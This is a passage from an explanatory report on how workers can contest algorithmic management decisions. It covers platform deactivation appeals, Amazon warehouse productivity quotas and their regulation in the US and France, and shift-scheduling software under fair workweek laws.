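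The companies say the law would stop them from using their business judgment to decide who may use their apps. Amazon also cites Woods's ruling. But the argument about a narrow class may be weaker here, because more people lose their accounts. Instacart deactivated about 5% of its workers in the past year, or around 600 of 12,000. Amazon's rate was 2.9%, or about 2,100 of the 73,400 people who deliver for it in their own cars.

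Los Deliveristas Unidos, a delivery workers' group, argues that the threat of deactivation pressures couriers to rush, which makes the streets less safe. If so, the law would also benefit pedestrians and other road users, the kind of wider public interest that Woods found missing from the drivers' law.

### Australia's national tribunal

Australia gives the final decision to a national tribunal. Since 26 February 2025, platform workers who are not employees have been able to bring unfair deactivation claims to the Fair Work Commission. They must have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months and earn less than a set limit. They normally have 21 days to apply, much less than the 90 days Seattle allows for an internal challenge.

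The Commission considers whether the platform had a valid reason related to the worker's ability or conduct. It also considers whether the platform followed the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, government rules on matters such as warning workers and letting them respond. If the deactivation was unfair, the Commission can order the platform to restore the worker's access and make up lost pay.

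A platform can still act quickly, because suspending a worker for up to seven business days does not count as unfair if the platform has reasonable grounds, such as a safety risk or suspected fraud.

| | Seattle | New York's Local Law 52 (blocked) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Delivery couriers and some other app-based workers | Uber and Lyft drivers | Platform workers with six months' regular work and earnings below a limit |
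| Who hears the appeal | The company, then a court | A city agency or a court | The Fair Work Commission |
| Immediate suspension | For egregious misconduct, with an investigation normally finished in 14 days | For egregious misconduct | Up to seven business days on reasonable grounds |
| Main protection | Reasonable policy, fair investigation and proportionate penalty | Just cause or a genuine economic reason | A valid reason and a fair process |

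An independent appeal is most useful when the worker and the company disagree about what happened or whether the rule is fair. A company can correct its own obvious mistakes more quickly, such as software misreading a driving licence. But a company's own reviewer may hesitate to overturn a colleague's decision, and is unlikely to decide that the company's policy is unlawful. Seattle's combination therefore makes sense, though its second stage would be more useful if workers had a cheaper option than a lawsuit.

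### Safety and the case for immediate suspension

The companies have a strong argument that some workers must lose access before a hearing. A passenger may be alone in a car with a driver who was reported to the platform for sexual assault an hour earlier. A wrongly suspended driver loses some earnings, which can be repaid, but a dangerous driver who keeps working may assault another passenger. CTV News reports that Uber and Lyft warned that New York's law would keep unsafe drivers on the road, including some accused of sexual misconduct.

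None of the three laws imposes a notice period without exceptions, though this risk would be a good reason to reject a law that did. In Seattle, a company can deactivate a worker before it finishes investigating an allegation of egregious misconduct, such as endangering someone's safety, deliberately causing economic harm, or threatening or harassing a customer. The company normally has 14 days to finish the investigation and must explain any delay in writing.

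New York's exception to its notice rule may be too narrow. According to Reason, it covers only "*imminent* danger to other persons", and the council rejected broader wording that covered conduct that "endangers others". Insurance Journal describes egregious misconduct as including violence, sexual harassment and discrimination, which sounds broader. If Reason is right, a company might worry that an assault reported a week late no longer counts as an imminent danger. The city could solve this by adopting wording closer to Seattle's while keeping the right to an independent appeal.

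A company that suspends a driver immediately must still decide what to do if its investigation can't establish the truth. Suppose a passenger reports that a driver touched them, the driver denies it, and there is no recording. After two weeks, the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the report is true. It can't show that the assault more likely than not happened, so under a standard like Seattle's it would have to let the driver return, even though many passengers would refuse to ride with them.

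This is the companies' best argument against a strict standard of proof. But if a company ends drivers' livelihoods over a 40% chance of guilt, it should expect six of every ten drivers it removes on that basis to be innocent. No procedure completely protects both passengers and drivers. A company could at least look for similar complaints from unrelated passengers, or require a camera in the car as a condition of returning.

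Fast suspension also puts the cost of false alarms on workers. A driver who normally makes $200 a day loses $2,000 if an investigation takes ten working days, even if the company then clears them. Requiring the company to repay that money would give it a reason to investigate quickly. Australia's rule probably doesn't require repayment for short suspensions, because a suspension of up to seven business days is not unfair if the platform had reasonable grounds, even if the suspension turns out to be mistaken.

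### Protecting complainants and fraud checks

It is hard to protect the privacy of people who complain about couriers. Instacart argues that even "limited detail" can let a worker identify the customer who filed a report. A courier who learns the date of a complaint may remember which delivery it concerned and therefore where the customer lives, which someone who has reported harassment has good reason to fear.

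But a courier can't answer an accusation without knowing roughly what it is. An independent reviewer could read the full complaint, question both sides separately and give the courier a summary without identifying details. This is less fair to the courier than full disclosure, because the summary may leave out the fact that would disprove the complaint, but it is better than letting the company alone decide what to withhold. A customer who reports missing groceries usually needs less protection than one who reports a threat.

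In the lawsuit over delivery workers, Uber also repeats its argument from Amsterdam that explaining fraud decisions would help people evade detection.

Explaining a deactivation can sometimes help an innocent worker without helping fraudsters much. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes Gregory Hardin, a driver who says Uber deactivated his account two weeks after he bought a new iPhone. Hardin says Uber had flagged the account for being logged in on another device. This can be a sign that someone is sharing an account, but it also happens when a driver replaces a phone. Someone who shares an account already knows it is open on two phones, so this explanation would tell them little. Hardin could respond to it by sending Uber the receipt for his new phone.

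### Why reinstatement figures differ so much

Two American figures seem to give opposite impressions of how often platforms wrongly deactivate workers. In Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, nearly half of the workers who had been deactivated were later cleared of wrongdoing. Walk-Morris reports Chicago city data showing that fewer than 4% of more than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hail platforms were reinstated.

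These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The Texas survey asked workers on various platforms whether they had ever been deactivated, which can include a suspension that lasted a day. It may also have missed permanently removed workers who had left platform work. The Chicago figure is the share of all removed drivers, whether or not they appealed, who got their accounts back. If it mainly covers permanent removals, it leaves out many cases that platforms resolve quickly.

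Both results could be true at once. Suppose platforms in a city deactivate 1,000 drivers in a year, 700 temporarily and 300 permanently. The platforms investigate the temporary cases and clear 450 of those drivers.

Of the 300 permanent removals, 60 are mistakes. Only 25 of those 60 drivers appeal, because the others have found different work or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. Another 15 drivers appeal even though the platforms were right to remove them. The platforms reinstate 10 drivers, all of whom they had removed by mistake.

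| What someone might measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all deactivated drivers who were cleared | 460 of 1,000 | 46% |
| Share of permanently removed drivers who were reinstated | 10 of 300 | 3.3% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Share of permanent removals that were mistakes | 60 of 300 | 20% |

A survey of all 1,000 drivers would show that nearly half were cleared, as in Texas, while a city that counted only permanent removals would find that fewer than 4% were reinstated, as in Chicago. Readers could not tell from either figure that a fifth of the permanent removals were mistakes.

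The reinstatement rate also depends on how the platforms treat appeals. If they rejected all 40, the rate would fall to zero, but there would still be 60 mistakes. If they gave second chances to some drivers who had broken the rules, the rate would rise even though the original decisions were no better. A low rate may therefore mean that a platform makes few errors, that few people appeal, or that reviewers rarely change a decision.

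To estimate the error rate, a city would need independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of deactivations, including those nobody appealed. The reviewers would need the original evidence as well as the worker's account. They should report temporary suspensions separately, since a one-day suspension over an expired document does much less harm than a permanent removal.

More than 96 of every 100 drivers removed in Chicago did not get their accounts back, which is worrying even though the figure isn't an error rate. Advocates told Walk-Morris that the appeals processes at Uber and Lyft favour the companies, and a higher reinstatement rate would have been some evidence against that.

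### Working out what a driver is owed

Drivers who win an appeal may still have to prove how much money they lost. Rao, Dalal and Schwartz (2025, *FareShare*) spent six months designing a tool for this with the largest ride-hail drivers' union in Washington State. They then studied its use for three months, during which 178 people signed up for accounts.

Lost earnings are hard to calculate. A driver who averaged $900 a week and was locked out for six weeks might claim $5,400. The company could reply that the average came from an unusually busy month, that the driver saved money on fuel, or that they earned $1,500 on another app. Someone has to collect months of pay records and apply the same method to each case. When union staff do this by hand, they can make mistakes that the company will use to dispute the whole claim.

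Rao and colleagues found that the tool could cut the time needed to calculate lost wages by more than 95%. It also eliminated errors from manual data entry and helped the union's legal team prepare reports for arbitration, in which a neutral outsider decides the dispute. The researchers encountered problems with trust, consent and getting people to use the tool. Drivers have reason to be careful with detailed records of their work and earnings, even when a union asks for them.

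The study suggests that unions can make appeals cheaper by doing the same work for many drivers. It tested whether software could help with part of a claim, so it doesn't show how many drivers won back their accounts or pay. Washington already gives unions a role in the process. Under the Washington Administrative Code, a ride-hail company that deactivates a driver must state the reason and the policy the driver broke, and tell the driver that they may have a right to appeal with representation from a driver resource centre.

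In August 2026, Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a law that allows ride-hail drivers to unionise and prepares for a new appeals process. Massachusetts and California have also given drivers the right to unionise. A union with bargaining rights could negotiate over the grounds for deactivation and represent drivers who have already lost their accounts.

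## Amazon warehouses: work quotas and automated discipline

An Amazon warehouse worker who gets a warning for being too slow can speak to a manager in the same building, while drivers and couriers who lose their accounts may only be able to contact a support team in another country. The manager can excuse a gap in the worker's scanning record, but may have no say over the pace the company expects. Several American states now require warehouse employers to disclose their quotas in writing. France's data protection authority went further and objected to some of the measurements.

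### How scans become warnings

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes Amazon's system from workers' accounts. Workers start a shift by scanning the barcode on their badge, which links every later scan to their name. Pickers, who collect items for orders, scan a container, a shelf and an item each time. Stowers scan items as they shelve them, and packers as they box them. Software counts the items each worker handles per hour and shows this number, which workers call their "rate", on a screen at the workstation. In online forums, workers described an expected rate of over 200 items an hour for new pickers and 420 in the busiest seasons.

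The software also measures the time between scans. After a gap of a few minutes it records "time off task", whether the worker was chatting, using the toilet or waiting for a conveyor to restart. Some jobs, such as restocking packing stations or training new staff, involve no scanning. People doing these jobs appear idle in the system unless they or a manager enter a code by hand.

Documents from American labour cases show how these figures led to discipline in earlier years. In April 2019 The Verge published a letter that Amazon's lawyer had written in a case before the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. The lawyer wrote that the system automatically generated warnings and dismissals over productivity, without input from supervisors. Amazon told The Verge that about 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore warehouse in the case had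 lost their jobs for low productivity between August 2017 and September 2018. It also said that supervisors could override the system.

Amazon had a reason to emphasise the automation. The worker in that case alleged retaliation for activity that labour law protects, and a dismissal generated by software would suggest that no manager had singled anyone out. In Amsterdam, Uber had a reason to emphasise human involvement, because EU law restricts decisions made by software alone. A company's account of its managers' role can therefore depend on which law it is trying to satisfy.

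In June 2022 Motherboard published guidelines from another NLRB case, about a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. A worker with 30 minutes of time off task in one day could get a written warning. Three such days within a year, or 120 minutes in a single day, could lead to dismissal. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees also described dismissal after two hours off task. Amazon had announced in June 2021 that it would average time off task over a longer period.

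The company has since described a more flexible system. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, Amazon says it evaluates performance over a long period and in relation to the whole site. Workers can look up their performance and ask a manager about it. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that Amazon says it has no fixed quotas.

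Averaging is fairer than judging a worker on a single bad day, but comparing workers with one another makes a warning harder to contest. If a warehouse warns anyone who picks fewer than 300 items an hour, a picker can check during the shift whether 310 is enough. If it warned the slowest 5% instead, whether 310 was enough would depend on how fast everyone else worked. A picker who kept up last month's pace could get a warning because colleagues had sped up, much as a Foodinho rider's score could fall when other riders improved.

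### Contesting a warning after a conveyor jam

Suppose a picker named Rosa works ten-hour shifts with a target of 300 items an hour. Leaving breaks aside, she normally picks 315 an hour. On Tuesday the conveyor at her station jams for 40 minutes. She picks 2,940 items in the other nine hours and 20 minutes, and the software divides that number by ten hours to get a rate of 294.

Rosa has missed the target by 2%, although she was 5% above it whenever the conveyor was running. To average 300 items an hour for the day, she would have had to pick about 321 an hour while it was running. The jam also counts as 40 minutes of time off task, enough for a written warning under the Staten Island guidelines.

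A weekly average would protect Rosa. If she works four shifts and the other three go normally, her average is almost 310. It wouldn't protect a colleague who normally picks 302, because the same jam would lower their average to 297. Leaving the 40 minutes out of the calculation is the better correction, but Rosa would have to establish what happened.

| What Rosa needs to show | Evidence | Who has it |
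|---|---|---|
| When she stopped scanning | Her own scan records | Amazon, though some laws let her request a copy |
| Why she stopped | The conveyor's fault log or a repair request | Amazon |
| That others stopped too | Scan records from stations on the same conveyor | Amazon, though colleagues may remember the jam |
| How the company calculated the warning | The target and the rule for stoppages | Amazon |
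| Whether a manager has already corrected the record | The history of changes to her time record | Amazon |

Rosa's own scan records are the easiest evidence for her to get, but they prove very little, because a jam and a long break both appear as 40 minutes without a scan. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal blog post, reports that Amazon itself gave the French regulator three typical causes of idle time: a technical problem, an employee who needs help with the task, and excessive unauthorised breaks. The fault log would quickly show whether there was a jam. A company could also connect the log to the productivity software, so that workers were automatically excused when their conveyor stopped. When Cheon and Erickson did their research, one worker told them that stoppages still counted as misses.

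Without the log, Rosa's best option is to speak to her manager on the same day. A manager who saw the jam can clear the gap in a minute, but may not remember the jam three weeks later.

### What warehouse workers told researchers

Cheon and Erickson's study of Amazon warehouse workers is useful because most research on algorithmic management covers gig platforms. From September 2020, Cheon followed three online communities run by the workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. Cheon worked on the research for at least 20 hours a week during two periods, in autumn 2021 and early summer 2022. Cheon also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 American states, for an average of 81 minutes each. All had started in the lowest-ranking jobs, and none was a manager.

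The sample may not be representative, because people who discuss their job online may be unhappier or better informed than their colleagues, and many of the people Cheon approached refused to talk, often citing a non-disclosure agreement. Sixteen interviews also can't establish how often managers accept an explanation. The fieldwork ended in 2022, so some practices may have changed.

Several interviewees had worked out for themselves how Amazon tracked them. One learned about it in the first week, when managers mentioned how many packages the worker was handling, and looked for an explanation online instead of asking them. Workers rarely swapped advice in person because the pace was fast and most workstations were isolated. They used online forums instead, but someone in another warehouse can't confirm local events, such as whether a worker's conveyor jammed on a particular day.

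To contest a gap in the record, workers had to explain it to a manager. One called this "bridging" dead time. Sometimes the manager accepted the explanation and cleared the gap, and sometimes the worker got a verbal warning for something that wasn't their fault. The system wrongly recorded another worker as being on break for an hour. That worker got the error corrected easily, but attributed this to a good relationship with management.

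Unlike a support agent who can only confirm what is on a screen, these managers can walk over to the conveyor, ask the person at the next station, and edit the time record. An Uber driver in Portugal could hardly have expected a reviewer in Krakow to do the same. But managers can also abuse their power to edit. One interviewee said managers recoded working hours to improve their own throughput figures, which suggests they have an interest in the numbers they are supposed to check.

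A manager's power to correct errors may also not help a worker whose record is accurate. Suppose Rosa misses her target because she spent the day picking popcorn machines while a colleague picked chocolate bars. She did pick fewer items, so there is no error to correct. One interviewee complained that the metrics didn't account for how hard some items are to handle. To help Rosa, a manager would need authority to adjust the target or ignore it. Without that authority, the manager might have to issue the warning even if they sympathised with her.

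Some workers preferred to improve their recorded numbers themselves. A picker printed the barcodes for items and shelves and scanned them in one place instead of walking to each shelf. A stower with ten copies of the same book scanned them all in a row before shelving them together, which made the work look very fast. Others logged out of the scanner for five minutes, hoping to get a shorter route, or asked a neighbour to scan an item for them while they took a break.

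Like the couriers who game dispatch software, these workers were solving an immediate problem without asking permission. Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where workers enjoyed beating their quotas and so ended up cooperating with management. Most of the warehouse tricks also raised recorded output. If Amazon compares workers with one another, one picker's trick can make an honest colleague look slow.

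The researchers found little evidence that workers acted together to challenge the metrics. They suggest this may be because the system measures each person individually, or because Amazon closely monitors attempts to form unions.

### The American quota laws

California's Warehouse Quotas law, which took effect in 2022, requires employers to give workers written notice of any quota, including the number of tasks per hour and the discipline for missing it, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas* (2024). Employers may not discipline anyone for missing a quota they haven't disclosed, or one that prevents workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet.

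Workers in California can also request their own work-speed data for the last 90 days, but only if they believe a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety rule. The employer has 21 days to supply the data. Rosa could make this request if she had skipped lunch to make up for the jam, but perhaps not otherwise.

Athrappully (2024) lists Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington as states with similar laws. New York lets current employees request their own data at any time, along with six months of aggregated data on similar workers at the site. The aggregated data would help a picker show that a target was unrealistic because few colleagues met it. It wouldn't help Rosa much, because a 40-minute jam wouldn't show up in a six-month average. She needs the conveyor's fault log, which a right to work-speed data doesn't clearly include.

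California's largest penalty under the law concerned two Amazon warehouses. In May 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner cited the company for failing to give workers there written quotas. 404 Media reports 46,697 violations at the Moreno Valley warehouse and 12,320 at the Redlands warehouse. At $100 per violation, the penalty totaled $5,901,700. KQED reports that nearly 3,000 workers were affected, so the penalty comes to about $2,000 per worker.

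Amazon argued that it did not need written quotas because it evaluated workers against their peers. Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower replied that the law covers any speed workers must reach to avoid discipline, whatever the employer calls it. Carrie Stone, who worked at the Moreno Valley warehouse, said in a statement quoted by Athrappully that she had been written up for missing her rate by one point, though she did not know the target.

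The commissioner has the better argument. If only fixed numbers counted as quotas, an employer could avoid the law by replacing "300 items an hour" with "faster than most of your colleagues". An employer that wants to compare workers could still comply by promising not to discipline anyone who reaches a stated minimum. Publishing last week's cut-off would be less useful, because the cut-off could rise this week.

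Amazon appealed the citations, and KQED reported in 2024 that the case was awaiting a hearing. By June of that year, California had fined five entities a total of $7.8 million under the law, according to a worker centre cited by Athrappully. Amazon's share was about three-quarters. García-Brower said her office had contacted more than 1,000 employers and given those that were not complying a chance to correct their practices, but that Amazon had "declined to engage".

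Inspections like these matter because few workers complain. Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024) reports 168 complaints in 2022 under a law that covers warehouses throughout the state. Workers who don't know that a quota exists are unlikely to report that their employer failed to disclose it.

The main weakness of these laws is that they allow very demanding quotas, provided employers disclose them and the quotas leave time for breaks and don't violate safety rules. But written quotas give workers a specific number to dispute. A union can compare targets at two warehouses, and a worker can point out that 420 items an hour leaves less than nine seconds for each one.

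### The French fine and Amazon's appeal

France's regulator, the CNIL, asked whether Amazon should collect such detailed data at all. It inspected the company's French warehouses in November 2019 and fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million on 27 December 2023. In CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator accepted that Amazon could use scanners to run its warehouses but objected to three measurements:

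- The "Stow Machine Gun" indicator recorded an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- The "idle time" indicator recorded periods of ten minutes or more without a scan.
- The "latency" indicator recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The first measurement counted against people who worked too fast, because Amazon considered very quick scans a sign of mistakes. A stower who scanned ten copies of a book in a row might well have triggered it. The CNIL was concerned about the other two because workers might have to justify any interruption, however short.

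Wolters Kluwer's post describes how the data could lead to discipline. Idle time appeared on supervisors' screens as a blue bar. If a worker had too much idle time, or if their weekly performance fell by more than 10%, Amazon sent them an "awareness letter" to discuss retraining. The CNIL found that disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed these letters.

The regulator also objected to Amazon keeping every worker's detailed data for 31 days. It thought real-time data and weekly statistics would be enough to help workers who were struggling, plan shifts and evaluate performance. During the proceedings, Amazon announced it would cut this period to seven days. According to *Employee Monitoring* (2024), a note by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, the company also chose to disable the fast-scan indicator and raise the threshold for idle time from ten to 30 minutes.

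Amazon appealed the decision in March 2024. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land, the court found all three indicators lawful. It reasoned that the fast-scan measure did not force anyone to work at a particular speed, and that the idle-time measure ignored short pauses and did not govern workers' legal breaks. The latency measure applied only just before and after scheduled breaks, which is much narrower than the CNIL's summary suggests.

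The court upheld the finding on data retention and called the breach "serious negligence". Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. It had not contested other violations, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly and its weak security for video surveillance.

The court's reasoning is sound on privacy, since a company has some legitimate interest in knowing that a scanner has been idle for ten minutes. But it gives less protection to a worker who faces a warning. A lawful indicator can still give a misleading result, and Rosa's jam would trigger the alert whether the threshold was ten minutes or 30. She needs a rule requiring a supervisor to find out why she stopped before the idle time counts against her.

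Limits on data retention can even hurt workers in her position. If Amazon deletes detailed records after seven days and warns Rosa on the tenth, she can no longer show when the gap began and ended. A weekly statistic would show only that she picked fewer items than usual. The GDPR allows companies to keep data they need for legal claims, so a sensible solution would be to delete most records quickly but keep those behind any warning until the deadline for contesting it has passed.

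European workers have some advantages over Americans. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) notes that the GDPR applies to data on how fast a person picks goods, so Rosa could request hers in France without claiming that she had missed a break. Most EU countries also require a valid ground for dismissal. In nearly all American states, an employer can generally dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so proving that the conveyor jammed might not save Rosa's job there.

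### Pace and injury

Some objections to the quotas concern workers' health more than the accuracy of the data. García-Brower argued that undisclosed quotas push people to work faster and skip breaks, which can lead to more injuries. This is plausible, because workers who don't know their quota may keep speeding up to be sure of meeting it. But the California citations were for missing paperwork, and the state did not have to prove that the pace had injured anyone.

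In July 2024, after a year-long hearing, Judge Stephen Pfeifer threw out citations in which Washington State alleged that the pace of work in Amazon's warehouses was hazardous. The ruling was not yet public when Claims Journal (2024) reported on it, but Amazon said the judge had found too little evidence that the pace was dangerous and had recognised the company's progress on safety.

In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate committee on health and labour, led by Bernie Sanders, published contrary evidence from an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, which had found a link between the pace of work and injuries. The staff accused Amazon of rejecting the changes the study recommended. Amazon replied that a second internal team had reviewed the study and found its conclusions invalid. Independent researchers could help resolve the dispute if they had both the injury records and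 the scan data, because they could then compare injury rates among people doing the same job at different speeds.

Workers who sue over the quotas face a similar lack of information. WorkCompCentral's *Court Dismisses Lawsuit Over Amazon Quotas* describes a federal case in California in which workers claimed that hourly quotas discriminated against older employees by exposing them to more injuries. The judge dismissed the lawsuit as too vague, partly because it did not identify a specific discriminatory policy. The judge also did not accept that declining strength automatically makes older workers more likely to be injured. In Bologna, by contrast, the court held Deliveroo's silence about its scoring formula against the company, so the unions could win without knowing the formula's details.

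A union could bargain over the pace without first proving that it was unlawful. It could seek lower targets for heavy items, or a rule that conveyor stoppages never count against anyone. In June 2026 an NLRB judge ordered Amazon to bargain with the Teamsters union at a delivery centre in San Francisco, where a majority of a group of employees had supported the union in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Ordered by NLRB Judge to Recognize Union in San Francisco* (2026) warns that the order relies on a precedent that President Trump's appointees to the board could reverse.

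## Shift-scheduling software in shops and restaurants

A shop assistant who loses a shift because the store expects fewer customers has not been accused of anything, and there is often no error to correct. This makes the decision harder to contest than a warning given to an Amazon picker, who can at least argue that the warning is wrong. Several American cities and Oregon have responded by making employers pay for late schedule changes, usually whether or not the change was justified.

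In *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*, Schneider and Harknett (2026) report that 63% of American service workers surveyed between 2023 and 2025 had the timing of a shift changed, and 15% lost a whole shift.

### How a forecast cuts a shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how retailers build a schedule. The finance department starts with the store's sales or customer numbers for the same week of the previous year, and a program adjusts them for business trends and the weather. A second calculation turns this forecast into hours of labour. Software then divides the hours into shifts and assigns them, first to full-time staff and then to part-timers when they have said they are free. It typically looks for the cheapest set of shifts that puts enough people in the store each hour, respects their availability and leaves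 them enough rest between shifts.

Suppose a clothes shop needs one employee for every 20 customers an hour, rounded up. A few days before a Thursday shift, a forecast of rain lowers the expected number of customers by 5%.

| Hour | Customers, first forecast | Staff needed | Customers, new forecast | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00–17:00 | 62 | 4 | 58.9 | 3 |
| 17:00–18:00 | 63 | 4 | 59.9 | 3 |
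| 18:00–19:00 | 63 | 4 | 59.9 | 3 |
| 19:00–20:00 | 61 | 4 | 58.0 | 3 |

A 5% drop in the forecast puts every hour just below 60 customers, so the software schedules a quarter fewer staff. The full-timers keep their hours, so it deletes a four-hour shift from Priya, a part-timer who works 20 hours a week at $20 an hour. She loses $80, a fifth of her weekly pay.

It is hard to say what Priya could appeal. The forecast was reasonable, even if the rain never comes. The ratio of staff to customers is defensible, and so is giving full-timers their hours first. Unlike Deliveroo's ranking of riders, the cut doesn't depend on anything she did. Few people would file a complaint over $80, and American employers generally don't owe part-timers a set number of hours. But if this happens twice a month, Priya loses almost $2,000 a year and can't be sure of making the rent.

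A forecast can also keep a store understaffed. If the store lost sales last year because it had too few staff, those low sales become the basis for this year's staffing. Williams and colleagues found that store managers knew about this problem but that the information didn't reach headquarters.

### What store managers can override

Managers at the clothing chain Gap could edit the software's schedules, and many did, because the software ignored differences in skill. At another retailer that Williams and colleagues cite, managers edited 70% of schedules.

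Managers had much less control over the total number of hours. If a Gap store exceeded its allotted hours, managers throughout the district received an email with that store highlighted in red. A manager who wanted to restore Priya's shift would have to take the hours from another worker or go over budget. Some people at headquarters attributed managers' complaints about the software to "emotional scheduling", a phrase the software's vendors promoted.

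Headquarters also caused many late changes. Customer numbers explained only 30% of the weekly variation in Gap's payroll hours, and managers blamed much of the rest on shipments, promotions and visits by executives. One manager expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another used 70 hours of staff time to prepare for a visit that never happened. The interviews can't show how much each cause contributed, and some changes came from employees calling in sick. But a better forecast of customer numbers won't prevent the changes that follow when the marketing department moves a promotion two days beforehand.

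### Putting a price on late changes

Press coverage and pressure from state officials brought some early improvements. In 2015 New York's attorney general challenged on-call shifts, which require workers to keep their time free even though a manager may cancel the shift hours before it starts. Six national retail brands stopped using them. The following year, eight more attorneys general joined a campaign aimed at 15 retailers, all of which ended the practice or promised to. But the campaign targeted one conspicuous practice and did nothing about ordinary cuts like Priya's.

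San Francisco introduced the first "fair workweek" law in 2015, and eight other municipalities and Oregon have followed. Nearly all the laws require 14 days' notice of schedules and extra pay for later changes. In Seattle, an employer owes one hour's pay for moving a shift and half the lost wages for cancelling or shortening one. Workers may refuse hours that weren't on the original schedule. They may also refuse a "clopening" (closing the store at night and opening it the next morning), and they earn time and a half if they accept.

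Under Seattle's rule, Priya would get $40 for her cancelled shift. She wouldn't have to show that the forecast was wrong or persuade a reviewer, and the shop wouldn't have to explain its software. Cancelling the shift would also save the shop only $40 instead of $80, so it might keep the fourth person on, improve its forecasts or stop moving promotions at the last minute. Unlike a successful appeal, the payment applies to every late cut, including those nobody would have complained about.

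The drawback is that employers can still make any schedule change they are willing to pay for. Priya is still $40 short, and she gets nothing if the shop cuts her hours early enough, for example by posting a schedule 15 days ahead that gives her 12 hours instead of 20. New York City protects fast-food workers better. Since 2021, their employers have had to keep schedules regular and can't cut a worker's hours by more than 15% without the worker's consent or a "bona fide economic reason". However, someone may have to judge whether the employer's reason is genuine.

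### The Gap experiment

Retailers have long assumed that stable schedules hurt their profits. Williams and colleagues tested this in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. Gap had just introduced two weeks' notice of schedules and abolished on-call shifts in all its American stores, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of those policies.

Nineteen stores adopted further measures, and nine served as controls. Managers in the treatment group tried to use standard shift times and give each person similar shifts every week. They offered some part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours. Employees could swap shifts through an app, and 13 of the stores received extra staff hours. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random. The other three had helped develop the programme and stayed in the treatment group, which slightly weakens the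 comparison.

Schedules became modestly more consistent, although the average employee didn't get more hours. The 2018 report found that median sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. A later analysis in the journal *Management Science*, summarised in Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*, found that sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, which raised productivity by 5.1%. The lower sales figure is probably safer, but it is still large for an industry in which companies often work hard for an extra 1–2%. *Study finds small scheduling improvements boost health and well-being* (2019) reports that sales associates also slept better.

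Even so, Gap cut its advance notice of schedules from two weeks to ten days when the study ended, and HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that it had not committed to stable scheduling. Williams and colleagues plausibly explain why companies keep unstable schedules. Payroll savings show up immediately in the accounts, but nobody records the sale a store lost because an inexperienced employee couldn't find the right size. If they are right, evidence that stable schedules pay for themselves may not persuade companies to adopt them.

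### What the laws changed

Seattle's law took effect in July 2017 and covers hourly workers at shops and restaurants with at least 500 employees worldwide. Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, compared these workers with people at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. They recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram ads and surveyed 754 Seattle workers before the law and 441 in its second year.

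The law's estimated effect is the change in Seattle minus the change in the other cities. Unpaid last-minute schedule changes became 19 percentage points less common in Seattle and 6 points less common in the other cities, so the estimated effect was a 13-point reduction. By the same method, the law increased the share of workers who had two weeks' notice by 11 points, the share who slept well by 11 and the share who were happy by 7. It reduced the share who had hardships such as hunger or unpaid bills by 10 points, but had no significant effect on psychological distress.

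The researchers had little data from before the law, so they couldn't check whether Seattle's trends already differed from those elsewhere. The effects were also smaller when they compared Seattle with the surrounding area. This may be because employers there changed their practices too, or because the main estimates are somewhat high. The researchers also predict that eliminating all unpredictability would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80%. That is a large extrapolation, because workers experienced an average of nearly three of the six kinds of unpredictability, and the law reduced that average by only 0.5.

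Newer research mostly supports the findings on schedules. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.*, used surveys of 87,123 workers to study these laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Philadelphia and Chicago. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 13 percentage points, while changes to shift times fell by 7 points and "clopenings" (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day) fell by 8. They found no significant effect on cancelled shifts. A smaller 2026 study of retail workers in Los Angeles found a 17-point fall in cancellations, but its estimates are imprecise.

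### Unpaid compensation and punished refusals

Fair workweek laws require employers to pay workers without an appeal, but many employers don't. In *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?*, Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025) asked 1,781 retail and food workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York what happened the last time a manager changed a shift.

| Payment received | Workers covered by a law | Workers nearby without one |
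|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for staying late | 59% | 41% |
| Extra pay for an added or moved shift | 60% | 38% |
| Some pay for a cancelled shift | 72% | 70% |
| Part of the lost pay after being sent home early | 32% | 31% |

The survey has no data from before the laws, so other differences between the areas may have affected the results. But it suggests that the laws increase pay for additional work and do little for people who lose hours.

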